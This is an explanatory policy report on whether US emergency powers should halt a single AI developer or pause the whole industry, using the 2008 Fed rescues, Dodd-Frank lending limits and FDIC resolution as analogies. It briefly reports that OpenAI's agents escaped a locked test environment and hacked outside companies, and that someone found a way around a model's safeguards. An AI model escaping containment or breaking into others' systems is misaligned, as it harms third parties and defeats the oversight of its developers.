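# Halting one AI developer or pausing the whole industry: the choice in emergency powers

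## What is the difference between halting one AI developer and pausing the industry?

A halt order is a government order to stop training an AI model, using it inside the company that built it, or releasing it to the public. A government that wants this power has to decide whether to target one company and its models or set a rule that halts every company doing the same kind of work. The US Congress faced a similar choice about financial firms after the 2008 financial crisis. It limited emergency loans to programs open to many borrowers and created a separate power to take over a single failing firm.

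The choice became a practical one for AI in 2026. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios recounted in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

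### What a halt order can stop

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It runs a very large amount of data through clusters of specialized chips, often for months, to adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. It then tests the model, trains it further, uses it internally and usually sells access to it.

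A law needs a more precise threshold than "at or near the highest level". The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, counting later rounds of training as well as the original run. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. The bill also sorts developers by revenue and spending, and the biggest ones have extra duties, such as hiring an outside verifier. The emergency power to order halts, however, applies to any company past the computing threshold, regardless of tier.

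Training, internal use and public release are separate activities, and an order can stop one while the others carry on.

Anthropic gave an example of a halt to training in November 2026, when it voluntarily delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage) of its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes that delay and a restriction on internal use, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve the next one. A government order could impose either restriction on a company that had not volunteered.

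Internal use is the least visible of these activities, and it matters more than outsiders might expect. By June 2026, according to Axios, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, another company, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its researchers' access to it. If the government had wanted to force OpenAI to do this, a ban on public release would not have worked, because the prototype had not been released.

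The June order against Anthropic is a clear example of a halt to public release, but it also restricted some internal use because it covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. The line between release and internal use is also unclear when developers give unreleased models to outside testers. The FRONTIER Act would not count this as deployment as long as the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

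Which activity to stop depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals will use a model to attack computer networks, stopping its release removes much of the danger, provided nobody steals the weights. If the worry is that the model will escape its developer's control, or will speed up the design of a successor that nobody understands, the dangerous work happens inside the company, and an order that stops only release lets that work continue.

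### One company, every company, and the forms in between

A single-developer order is a halt order that names one company or its models. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing on the June order, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the order as targeted, company-specific and unprecedented. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would follow the same pattern. Each must identify the developer and the model, describe the conduct that creates the risk, and state what would have to change for the order to end.

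An industry-wide pause doesn't name particular developers but applies to all who carry out a specified activity, such as training a model with more than a given amount of computing power. Deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems improve, which people in the field call pacing, also counts as a pause if the limit applies to everyone. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act, a bill now before Congress, would let a federal office require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within limits.

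An order halting one developer and an industry-wide pause differ in what the government has to show and in how they end. To halt one developer, the government relies on facts about one model, and the developer can usually work toward getting the order lifted by fixing the fault. A pause depends on facts about the whole field, and no company can end it by fixing a fault, because no single company's fault caused it. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what would be enough to lift the pause.

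Several arrangements lie between these two.

A government can name several companies in one order or a series of orders. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when separate decisions restricted Anthropic and OpenAI. After the action against Anthropic, officials concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and split the model into restricted tiers. Nolan describes the period as having few rules and little transparency. A third developer with a model nearly ready would have had to guess whether it would be restricted next.

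An order can instead cover every model above a capability level, whoever built it. This idea predates the events of 2026. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for tying pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Governments and companies have since adopted parts of this approach. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on further development or release. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do about them, but the developers write these policies themselves.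 For a capability-based halt order, the government would have to set the threshold and have a trusted way to test which models exceed it, which is much harder than counting arithmetic operations.

The reach of this form of order changes with time. When it takes effect, perhaps only one company has a model above the line, and the order works just like a single-developer order. Six months later, three more companies may have crossed the line, and the same text would then be close to an industry-wide pause.

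An order can also cover models derived from the one it names. Otherwise, the developer could retrain the halted model slightly, rename it and carry on. Under the FRONTIER Act, orders extend by default to any model made by altering the halted model's weights, whether through further training, compression or merging with another model. They also extend to later models trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. This could in principle affect other companies, since one developer can train a model on text that another developer's model produced. It is unclear how far it would, because the bill binds the named developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. A rival that had collected the outputs on its own seems to fall outside that list.

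An order against a single company can also become general through the reason given for it. Anthropic believed the June order was issued because someone had found a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company argued that every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses of this kind, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its argument is sound in form. If all developers share the fault that justifies halting one, a government that treats like cases alike has ordered an industry-wide pause, whether it meant to or not.

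### What Congress did about banks

In the 2008 crisis, mortgage losses spread through the financial system until even firms unconnected to housing struggled to borrow. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used an emergency lending power to save particular firms, supporting the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns to JPMorgan and rescuing the insurer AIG. It also opened programs for whole markets, including one for commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies use to cover running costs. Business Law Today's *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* notes that observers now widely regard the lending as a success in keeping the system stable. Congress still narrowed the power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which kept the broad programs but ended loans to single failing firms. Yellen (2015), *Opening Statement on the draft final rule*, by the Federal Reserve's then chair,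 explains that Congress replaced those loans with a resolution framework, a process by which the government takes over a failing firm to sell it or wind it down.

This distinction rests on two ideas from economics, moral hazard and systemic risk. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A bank that expects a rescue can make riskier bets, and its lenders have less reason to ask about them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, a briefing for members of Congress on emergency lending, lists moral hazard among the drawbacks to weigh against the benefits. Systemic risk is the danger that trouble in one firm or market spreads until the whole system stops working. Governments intervene to prevent this, even when they might otherwise let careless firms fail. Yellen pointed to the mortgages, car loans and student loans that households would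 have gone without. A rescue of one firm may contain systemic risk but greatly increase moral hazard. A program open to a whole market does less to reward any particular firm's recklessness.

Congress stopped the Federal Reserve from singling out a firm for help, but in the same law it let the government single out a firm for seizure. An order halting a single AI developer looks more like a seizure than a loan, because it burdens the firm. The limit on lending therefore doesn't show that emergency powers over AI should always be general.

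The two ideas behind the law, moral hazard and systemic risk, apply to AI better than its rules do. Moral hazard exists even before any government steps in, because a frontier developer keeps the profits from a risky model while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never dealt with the company. An industry-wide pause could add to it. If every halt stops all rivals for the same length of time, the company whose carelessness caused the halt does not fall behind them. Systemic risk has a counterpart in dangers shared across the field. Several companies may be close to the same dangerous capability at once, each under pressure to move fast and cut safety because the others will not wait. An order against one company does not relieve this pressure, which writers on AI policy call race dynamics.

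### Four tests for an order

Four tests help compare the two kinds of order: whether the order reduces the danger, whether it survives a court challenge, how it affects competition, and whether it is fair.

The most important criterion is whether an order reduces the danger. Halting one developer works well when the danger comes from a single model, such as a prototype that has broken out of its test environment, but poorly when other developers' models can already do the same thing. Anthropic said that the capability behind the June order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that was right, switching off Fable 5 removed little danger. An American industry-wide pause has the same problem with foreign developers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration objects to a pause on the grounds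 that the United States cannot pause because China will not.

To survive in court, an emergency order needs a statute that authorizes it, the procedure the law requires, and evidence for the government's reasons. The June order relied on export-control law, which Congress did not write with AI models in mind. The FRONTIER Act would create a power designed for the purpose. It would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk before any final order, and a federal court could review the order.

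Halting one developer lets its competitors gain customers and time, which also affects safety. Developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does worse by slowing down alone. The experts Nolan cites gave this as the reason the employees turned to the government, which could hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A single-developer order forces one company to slow down alone, which all of them fear. It might also make companies slower to report their own accidents, if a report could lead to an order that stops only them.

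Fairness overlaps with legality, but a lawful order can still be unfair. Fairness depends partly on procedure. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, without specific details of the security concern. The company, which says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, asked for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Fairness also depends on whether the burden falls on those who created the risk. A single-developer order can single out one company for a fault its rivals share, while an industry-wide pause can stop a careful developer for months because a careless one had an accident.

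## Why may the Federal Reserve no longer rescue a single firm?

The Federal Reserve lost the power to rescue a single firm in 2010, when Congress amended section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. The section, which dates from the Great Depression, had allowed emergency loans to "any individual, partnership, or corporation". It now allows them only through broad-based programs, which are open to a whole market or sector and not designed to save particular firms. The wording matters to anyone drafting a power to halt AI developers, because Congress and the Federal Reserve had to work out how to stop officials from tailoring a measure to one company and calling it general.

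### The power in 2008

Congress enacted Section 13(3) in 1932, but the Federal Reserve hardly used it before 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service, it made 123 loans to ordinary businesses between 1932 and 1936, worth $1.5 million in all, and made no other loans to nonbanks under the section until then.

The version in force that year set few conditions. Circumstances had to be "unusual and exigent", and at least five members of the Board of Governors, which runs the Federal Reserve, had to vote in favor. The regional Reserve Bank making the loan needed evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks, and it had to be satisfied with the collateral or guarantee behind the loan. The text did not require more than one borrower or the consent of anyone outside the Federal Reserve.

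Bear Stearns, which had nearly $400 billion in assets, warned the Federal Reserve on March 13, 2008 that it would not be able to pay its debts the next day. The Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC* describes the two loans that followed. In the first, on Friday, March 14, the New York Fed, one of the regional Reserve Banks, lent Bear Stearns $12.9 billion through JPMorgan, secured by assets worth $13.8 billion. Bear Stearns agreed over the weekend to merge with JPMorgan, and on Monday it repaid the loan with nearly $4 million in interest.

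JPMorgan did not want to take on all of Bear Stearns's mortgage assets, so the New York Fed created a company, Maiden Lane LLC, to buy about $30 billion of them, and lent it $28.82 billion for ten years, according to the New York Fed's *Maiden Lane Transactions*. JPMorgan lent the company roughly $1 billion more, and that loan would absorb the first losses. Both of the New York Fed's loans carried the primary credit rate, which is the rate banks pay on ordinary loans from the Federal Reserve.

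AIG's collapse was faster and its rescue much larger. The insurer had guaranteed credit-default swaps, contracts that work like insurance for debt holders, and much of that debt depended on subprime mortgages. As the mortgages lost value, AIG's trading partners demanded cash. On Friday, September 12, AIG told the New York Fed that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018) gives later estimates of $45 billion on Sunday, $75 billion on Monday and $93 billion on Tuesday, when AIG expected to run out of money within a day. A group of private banks worked through Monday night on a rescue loan but decided it was too risky.

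That Tuesday the Board approved a loan of up to $85 billion, and the government was to receive 79.9% of AIG's shares. Eleven of AIG's twelve directors voted to accept, judging it better than bankruptcy. The loan soon proved too small, and federal support for AIG, including money from the Treasury, eventually reached $182.3 billion. By the end of 2012 the government had recovered all of it, plus a gain of $22.7 billion.

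The Federal Reserve also created six programs for whole markets and used five of them. One bought commercial paper, and another lent to primary dealers, the large securities firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve and keep the market in government debt running. Others supported money market funds, and the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (TALF) helped finance car loans, student loans and small-business loans. The Federal Reserve charged higher interest rates than firms would pay in normal times, so they had a reason to leave the programs as markets recovered. Demand was hard to predict. The Treasury envisioned TALF as a $1 trillion program, but it peaked at $48 billion.

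Total credit under Section 13(3), to both single firms and whole markets, peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service, borrowers repaid all of it with interest, and the Federal Reserve earned more than $30 billion, over half of it from AIG.

### Why Congress ended loans to single firms

Officials were worried about moral hazard when they set AIG's terms, and repayment did not resolve that concern. According to the Department of Justice, they feared that if AIG got a better deal than private lenders would offer, other distressed companies would come to the Federal Reserve first. They also wanted to limit the windfall to AIG's shareholders, because thousands of other companies were going bankrupt without help.

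The harsh terms fell on AIG's owners, however. After a trial over the rescue, Wheeler (2015) found in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* that the banks that had traded with AIG were paid in full. Full payment gave those banks little reason to choose their trading partners more carefully.

Lending to single firms also left room for favoritism, or at least the suspicion of it. Wheeler, a judge on the Court of Federal Claims, compared AIG's 12% interest rate with the 3.25% to 3.5% offered to Citibank and Morgan Stanley, and concluded that the government had treated AIG "much more harshly" than other institutions in need. The government answered that the AIG loan carried unprecedented risk and that the private banks had also wanted a 79.9% stake in the company. Both arguments are plausible, but Section 13(3) gave no standard for choosing between them because it left the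 terms of each loan largely to the Federal Reserve.

Accountability was also weak. The Board could put $85 billion at risk in an afternoon without approval from Congress or the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service notes that the confidentiality of the lending was particularly unpopular, and describes the crisis as a turning point in the Federal Reserve's relationship with Congress.

### *Starr v. United States*

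The trial over AIG's terms resulted from a lawsuit that Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, filed against the government in 2011. Starr, controlled by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sought tens of billions of dollars and argued that no law allowed the government to take AIG's shares as a condition of a loan.

Witnesses at the 37-day trial included Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who had led the Federal Reserve, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis. In June 2015 Wheeler ruled that Section 13(3) permitted the loan and the interest but not the demand for shares, and that no federal law let a Reserve Bank replace a borrower's chief executive and run its business. A law firm advising the New York Fed had written in an email during the takeover that the government was "on thin ice and they know it". Starr still won no money,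 because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worth nothing.

An appeals court threw out even this victory in May 2017. Prost (2017), writing for the court in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had refused to sue, and not to its shareholders. AIG had issued the new shares, so if it gave up too much for the loan, the company itself was harmed. The court therefore never decided whether the Federal Reserve could lawfully demand the shares, the most disputed term of the rescue, although one judge wrote separately that Section 13(3) did not forbid it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, nine and a half years after the rescue, which left the question unsettled (SCOTUSblog, *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*).

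Philip Wallach, who wrote a book on the legality of the crisis response, expected the case to change little. In *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency*, published by Brookings, he argued that a rebuke that came nearly seven years late and awarded no damages would hardly worry officials in the next panic, and that Congress could do far more than a court to restrain them.

A halted AI developer could sue in its own name, so the rule that defeated Starr would not block its suit. If the company decided not to sue, the same rule would probably block its shareholders from suing.

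### What Congress changed in 2010

Section 1101 of the Dodd-Frank Act limited emergency loans to "any participant in any program or facility with broad-based eligibility". A program does not qualify if it is structured to remove assets from the books of "a single and specific company", as Maiden Lane did for Bear Stearns, or if its purpose is to help such a company avoid bankruptcy, as the AIG loan did.

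Every program also needs the Treasury secretary's advance approval, which gives the elected administration a veto over the central bank's emergency lending. Insolvent firms cannot borrow, and the collateral must be enough to protect taxpayers from losses. Within seven days of authorizing help, the Board must tell committees in both houses of Congress why it acted, who received the money, how much and on what terms. It must then send updates on the collateral and the cost every 30 days. The public gets details of the transactions a year after a program closes.

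The new wording left two gaps. A borrower counted as insolvent only if it had already entered bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, which AIG had not done on the day of its loan. The wording also banned helping "a single and specific company", which a determined official could read as allowing a program for two companies.

### The five-borrower minimum

Congress told the Federal Reserve to write detailed rules, and in December 2013 the Board proposed a draft that largely copied the statute. Senator David Vitter and others objected that the draft would let the Board save two failing firms by putting them in one program. In a letter to Vitter, Yellen (2015) explained how the final rule, which took effect in January 2016, dealt with the problem.

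Under the final rule (12 CFR 201.4), a broad-based program must be designed to provide liquidity, or ready access to cash, to an identifiable market or sector of the financial system. At least five people or firms must be eligible. The program must not be designed to help "one or more" specific companies avoid bankruptcy or resolution. The draft rule's wording was "single and specific company".

The five-firm minimum blocks a program for two firms. If that were the only limit, officials could evade it by grouping five failing firms together, but the ban on helping specific companies prevents that. In its published explanation of the rule, the Federal Reserve (2015) confirmed that a program to save more than five failing firms would also be unlawful.

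Counting eligible companies still helps identify a program that is worded generally but that only one company can use. Eligibility depends on meeting all of a program's terms, so a program for every insurer above a certain size would fail if only one insurer was that big. A drafter could use the same test for AI. A halt on all training above some amount of computing power is worded generally, but it is in effect a single-developer order if only one developer is training at that scale. Requiring a minimum number of affected companies would show this.

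The rule also widened the definition of insolvency. A firm now counts as insolvent if it has generally failed to pay its undisputed debts over the previous 90 days, or if the Board or the lending Reserve Bank finds it insolvent on other evidence. A solvent firm may not borrow to pass the money to an insolvent one. If a borrower lies about its solvency, it must repay everything at once, and the Federal Reserve will refer the case to law enforcement.

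Loans must carry a penalty rate, which is higher than the market rate in normal times but low enough to be useful in a crisis. The Board may ask for "other consideration" besides interest and fees. The rule does not specify whether this could include shares, the central question in the Starr case.

Each program must stop making new loans after a year unless five Board members and the Treasury secretary agree to renew it, and the Board must review it at least every six months. One commenter suggested that the Board seek a joint resolution of Congress before lending, but the Board rejected this, saying Congress had not asked for it.

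### Would the AIG loan pass today?

The Federal Reserve's explanation of its emergency lending rule cites the AIG and Bear Stearns loans as examples of lending that it could no longer do.

Only AIG was eligible for the loan of September 16, 2008, and the rule now requires at least five eligible borrowers. The loan was meant to keep AIG out of bankruptcy, a purpose the rule forbids however many firms are eligible. The money also went to AIG rather than to an identifiable market, even though officials acted because they feared for the whole financial system.

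AIG would have had less trouble with some of the other conditions. The Treasury secretary evidently supported the rescue, since he told AIG's chief executive to step down as a condition of the loan. The 12% interest rate would surely count as a penalty. Solvency and collateral are harder to judge. AIG was not yet in bankruptcy and still had a day's cash, but the Board could have declared it insolvent anyway. The loan was secured mainly by AIG's insurance subsidiaries. Their shares did not trade publicly, and state or foreign regulators could have seized the subsidiaries if AIG failed.

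Redesigning the AIG loan as a program would not have made it lawful under the rule. The Federal Reserve considered a single program for both AIG and Bear Stearns and concluded that the rule would forbid it. Inviting four healthy insurers to join AIG would meet the five-firm minimum, but the program would still be unlawful if its purpose was to rescue AIG.

The Federal Reserve could lawfully open a program for the whole commercial paper market and let AIG use it on the same terms as everyone else, provided AIG was solvent. But this would probably be inadequate, because the 2020 commercial paper program limited how much any one company could sell to it, and AIG needed $93 billion. If the program fell short, AIG would now face bankruptcy or the Orderly Liquidation Authority, the power to put a large failing financial firm into resolution.

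### The pandemic programs of 2020

In March 2020, as COVID-19 disrupted financial markets, the Federal Reserve opened six programs under the new limits. It revived the programs for commercial paper, primary dealers and asset-backed securities, and added one for money market funds and two for corporate bonds. Each program was open to a whole market, so it clearly met the five-borrower minimum. The Treasury secretary approved all six, and the Treasury pledged $10 billion against losses on each of them except the primary dealer program.

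General criteria excluded failing firms. The corporate bond programs, for example, bought only investment-grade debt or debt from investment-grade issuers, so a company already near bankruptcy would not normally qualify. Companies that sold commercial paper to the Federal Reserve paid a fee and an interest rate two percentage points above a market benchmark. The primary dealer program fits the penalty-rate requirement less obviously, because it charged only the rate banks pay for ordinary loans from the Federal Reserve.

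The Congressional Research Service's *The Size of Federal Reserve COVID-19 Programs* (2021) puts the peak of the Federal Reserve's pandemic response at $793 billion, in April 2020. The ban on rescuing single firms had not stopped it from lending on a very large scale.

Broad programs also caused political trouble. The 2020 programs eventually aimed to provide credit to small and medium-sized businesses, consumers and local governments as well as financial markets, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Fed’s Emergency Lending Powers Explained*. Labonte (2021), an economist at the Congressional Research Service, warned that as the pandemic dragged on, borrowers who were short of cash could become unable to repay. Lending to them would start to resemble government spending, which could threaten the Federal Reserve's political independence. After the programs for corporate bonds, local government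 debt and mid-sized businesses expired at the end of 2020, Congress barred the Federal Reserve from reopening them. Although the rule had stopped officials from choosing between companies, they still had to decide which sectors to support.

The limit still applied after the pandemic. In March 2023 the Federal Reserve opened a further program to banks generally, and its *Emergency Credit* (2024) still lists broad-based eligibility and the Treasury secretary's approval among the conditions for a loan.

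### Was the limit wise?

Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson have argued since the crisis that Congress took away tools the government may need in the next one. The AIG weekend is good evidence for their view. AIG's estimate of the cash it needed grew at least fivefold in four days, private lenders reviewed the company and declined to lend, and no program for a whole market would have delivered $85 billion to one insurer by Tuesday night. Even Wheeler, who condemned the terms of the rescue, thought AIG's failure would probably have set off a catastrophic chain of failures around the world. Trouble at one firm can itself be the emergency, and waiting until a whole market is in distress then means acting after much of the damage is done.

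Defenders of the limit can reply that the government can still act, because the same law created a way to seize a failing firm. They can also argue that the profits on the 2008 loans are weaker evidence than they seem. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the loans exposed taxpayers to more risk than ordinary lending to banks, even though they turned out well. The harm from moral hazard would also be missing from the accounts of the rescue, because it would appear later, in the risks that other firms took because they expected the same treatment.

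Broad lending succeeded in 2020, but the pandemic hit whole markets at once, which is the kind of crisis that broad programs suit best. That success does not show whether they could handle the much harder case of a single large firm collapsing in otherwise calm markets.

Other critics think the limit is too weak. Jeb Hensarling, then chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, said the 2015 rule left "the door wide open to future taxpayer-funded bailouts", as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending* reports. In two successive Congresses, the House passed bills to tighten Section 13(3) further. Yellen objected that the bills would "essentially repeal" what remained of the Federal Reserve's ability to act in a crisis, and her successor, Jerome Powell, also opposed further cuts to its discretion.

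Hensarling had some reason for concern. The 2008 version of Section 13(3) seemed to allow only lending, yet the Federal Reserve bought assets by setting up companies such as Maiden Lane and lending to them. The 2015 rule still allows it to lend through such companies, as long as the program is broad-based. Whether a program qualifies therefore depends largely on what it is "designed" to do, and the Board and the Treasury secretary judge that themselves, under time pressure. Congress would learn the details within a week, but by then the money could already have been lent. After Starr, it is far from clear that anyone harmed by a disguised rescue could get a court to rule on it.

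## How does US law take over a single failing firm, and is that enough in a crisis?

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the US government take control of one large failing financial firm and sell it or wind it down. Congress created this power, the Orderly Liquidation Authority, when it ended emergency loans to single firms such as AIG. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, runs the takeover. The FDIC had closed failed banks since the 1930s, but before 2010 it had no power over a bank's parent company or over financial firms that were not banks. So when AIG ran short of cash in 2008, officials could either lend it money or let it go bankrupt.

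Title II is the closest equivalent in banking law to an order halting a single AI developer. Unlike closing a bank, though, halting one developer may leave its rivals free to build the same dangerous product.

### Who has to agree

Three offices must agree before a takeover, so officials call the procedure the "three keys". For a typical banking group, according to the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024), the Federal Reserve's Board and the FDIC's board must each recommend the takeover by a vote of two-thirds of their serving members. The Treasury secretary then decides, after consulting the President.

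If the company or its largest US subsidiary is a securities dealer, two-thirds of the members of the Securities and Exchange Commission must vote in favor, in place of the FDIC's board. For an insurer, the director of the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office must approve. The Federal Reserve votes in every case. The written recommendation must explain, among other things, why bankruptcy would be unsuitable and how likely a private rescue is.

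Section 203(b) of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, then requires the secretary to find that:

- the company is in default or in danger of default;
- its failure, and its resolution under any other law, would seriously harm US financial stability;
- no viable private alternative would prevent the default;
- the effect on creditors, shareholders and others who deal with the company is appropriate, given the effect on financial stability;
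- the takeover would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account the cost to the Treasury and the danger of encouraging excessive risk-taking;
- a regulator has ordered the company to convert any debt that such an order can convert;
- the company meets the law's definition of a financial company.

A company is "in danger of default" if it will probably file for bankruptcy soon, is likely to lose nearly all its capital with no reasonable prospect of avoiding the loss, probably owes more than it owns, or probably cannot pay its debts as they fall due. In September 2008, AIG expected to run out of money within a day, so it would have met the last condition even if its assets were worth more than its debts.

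The test for harm to financial stability is much narrower. A badly run firm whose collapse would hurt only its own investors does not qualify and goes to bankruptcy court. Bankruptcy is the default even for the largest banking groups, which must file plans ("living wills") showing how they could go through bankruptcy without endangering everyone else. The government keeps no advance list of firms it would seize.

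If the company's board rejects the takeover, a federal court has 24 hours to review the secretary's decision. The secretary must explain the decision to congressional leaders within 24 hours of the FDIC's appointment, and the FDIC must publish a report within 60 days. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews every takeover.

### What happens to the firm

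The FDIC would prefer to step in late on a Friday, after US markets close, so that it has the weekend to prepare. It becomes the receiver, which manages the failed firm's assets and debts, and gains all the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers. Under the U.S. Code, the appointment lasts up to three years and can be extended twice, by up to a year each time, with more time if a lawsuit is still running.

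For the biggest banking groups, the FDIC plans to take over only the parent company, a strategy it calls "single point of entry". The parent mainly owns other companies, such as a bank and a securities dealer, and these would stay open under a temporary "bridge" company. Customers could keep using their checking accounts at the group's bank. The parent's shares and unsecured debts would remain in the receivership, where their holders would absorb the losses. The FDIC expects the process to take at least nine months, after which the old parent's creditors would probably receive shares and debt in a smaller, restructured company.

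The U.S. Code's *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions* requires the removal of the managers and directors responsible for the failure. The FDIC may also recover the pay that senior executives and directors received in the previous two years if they were substantially responsible for the failure, and in cases of fraud it can recover earlier pay too. It keeps a roster of vetted replacements. Most other employees would keep their jobs, because the FDIC needs people who know how the firm works.

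The same conditions settle the disputes that arose over AIG's chief executive and its shares. The FDIC must now remove the responsible managers and may not take an ownership stake in a firm it seizes. A takeover must be necessary for financial stability and not "for the purpose of preserving" the company. Under the U.S. Code, shareholders cannot hold directors liable for accepting a takeover in good faith, so a board under pressure has less reason to resist.

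### Who loses money, and in what order

Lenders with collateral keep their claim on it. For everyone else, the U.S. Code sets an order of payment, and each group gets paid only after the groups ahead of it have received everything they are owed:

1. the FDIC's costs as receiver;
2. money owed to the US government;
3. recent wages of ordinary employees, up to a limit per person;
4. contributions to employee benefit plans, also up to a limit;
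5. general creditors, including most bondholders;
6. subordinated creditors, who agreed in advance to wait behind the others;
7. pay owed to senior executives and directors;
8. shareholders.

Suppose $60 billion remains after the government and ordinary employees are paid. If general creditors are owed $70 billion, they get about 86 cents on the dollar, and subordinated creditors, executives and shareholders get nothing.

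Creditors in the same group normally receive the same share, but the FDIC can pay some of them more if this keeps essential operations going or raises the value of what is left. Wilmarth (2011) objected that this allows full protection for favored creditors, much the same complaint people made about AIG's trading partners. The FDIC has since adopted a rule that bars extra payments to shareholders, subordinated creditors and holders of debt with a term of more than a year. Short-term lenders, who can withdraw their money overnight, remain eligible. Protecting them may well stop a panic, but it also gives them less reason to care how a firm uses their money.

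### Where the cash comes from

A seized firm still has bills to pay, and private lenders may be unwilling to lend to it. Title II therefore set up the Orderly Liquidation Fund, through which the FDIC borrows from the Treasury and can offer guarantees to creditors. Loans from the fund are meant to keep the business running, not to cover its losses.

During the first 30 days, the FDIC may borrow up to 10% of the firm's total assets, as shown in its latest accounts. After that, or earlier if the FDIC has finished valuing the firm, the limit becomes 90% of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. AIG had about $1 trillion in assets in 2008, so the initial limit would have been roughly $100 billion. That is a little more than the $93 billion AIG said it needed on the day of its rescue, and far less than the $182.3 billion in federal support it eventually received. The later limit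 might have allowed more, but it would have depended on what AIG's assets were worth during a panic.

The Treasury secretary must approve a plan for winding down the firm before the FDIC can use the fund. To borrow beyond the initial limit, the FDIC also needs an agreed repayment schedule.

If selling the firm's assets does not raise enough to repay the Treasury within five years, the FDIC must collect the rest, first from creditors who received more than the liquidation alone would have paid them, and then from financial companies with at least $50 billion in assets and any other nonbank firms that the Federal Reserve supervises. Bigger and riskier companies pay at a higher rate. The FDIC can extend the deadline, with the Treasury secretary's approval, if collecting on time would seriously damage the financial system.

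This arrangement protects taxpayers, but it charges the surviving firms after the failure. The failed firm never pays a premium for the risk it created, and a careful competitor may have to help cover the cost. According to American Banker's *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, lobbyists for the big banks defeated proposals to make those banks pay into the fund in advance. Advance premiums would have been fairer, and they could have discouraged risk before a failure if riskier firms had paid more.

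### Why Congress allowed a takeover but not a loan

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the government can still lend tens of billions of dollars to a single company through the Orderly Liquidation Fund, but only if the company's existing owners and managers lose control of it.

Moral hazard explains most of the difference, because owners who lose their company in a takeover do not benefit from its recovery. Under the act, the purpose of Title II is to reduce the danger to the financial system in a way that "minimizes moral hazard", with creditors and shareholders bearing the losses. A firm therefore gains an advantage from being the only one singled out for a government loan, but not from being the only one taken over.

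An administration could still abuse a power to seize companies by using it against one it disliked. Loans carry less of this risk because a company can turn them down. Requiring the Federal Reserve and a second regulator to recommend a takeover makes abuse harder, as does requiring findings about default and financial stability. Lawmakers could include similar safeguards in a law to halt AI developers without copying anything else from banking.

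Officials may put off a takeover because it wipes out shareholders and removes the company's leaders, and they may keep hoping that the firm will recover. The FDIC acknowledges the tension between giving a troubled firm enough time and acting before its money runs out. If officials wait too long, the firm has less left to support its subsidiaries and will probably need more from the Treasury.

### A power that the government has never used

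The FDIC's 2024 overview said the government had never used the agency's Title II powers, and it still had not by December 2026. When the overview came out, then-FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg said the failure of one of the largest US banks would be extraordinarily challenging under any circumstances. He accepted that people would doubt the plan until the FDIC had carried it out successfully (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

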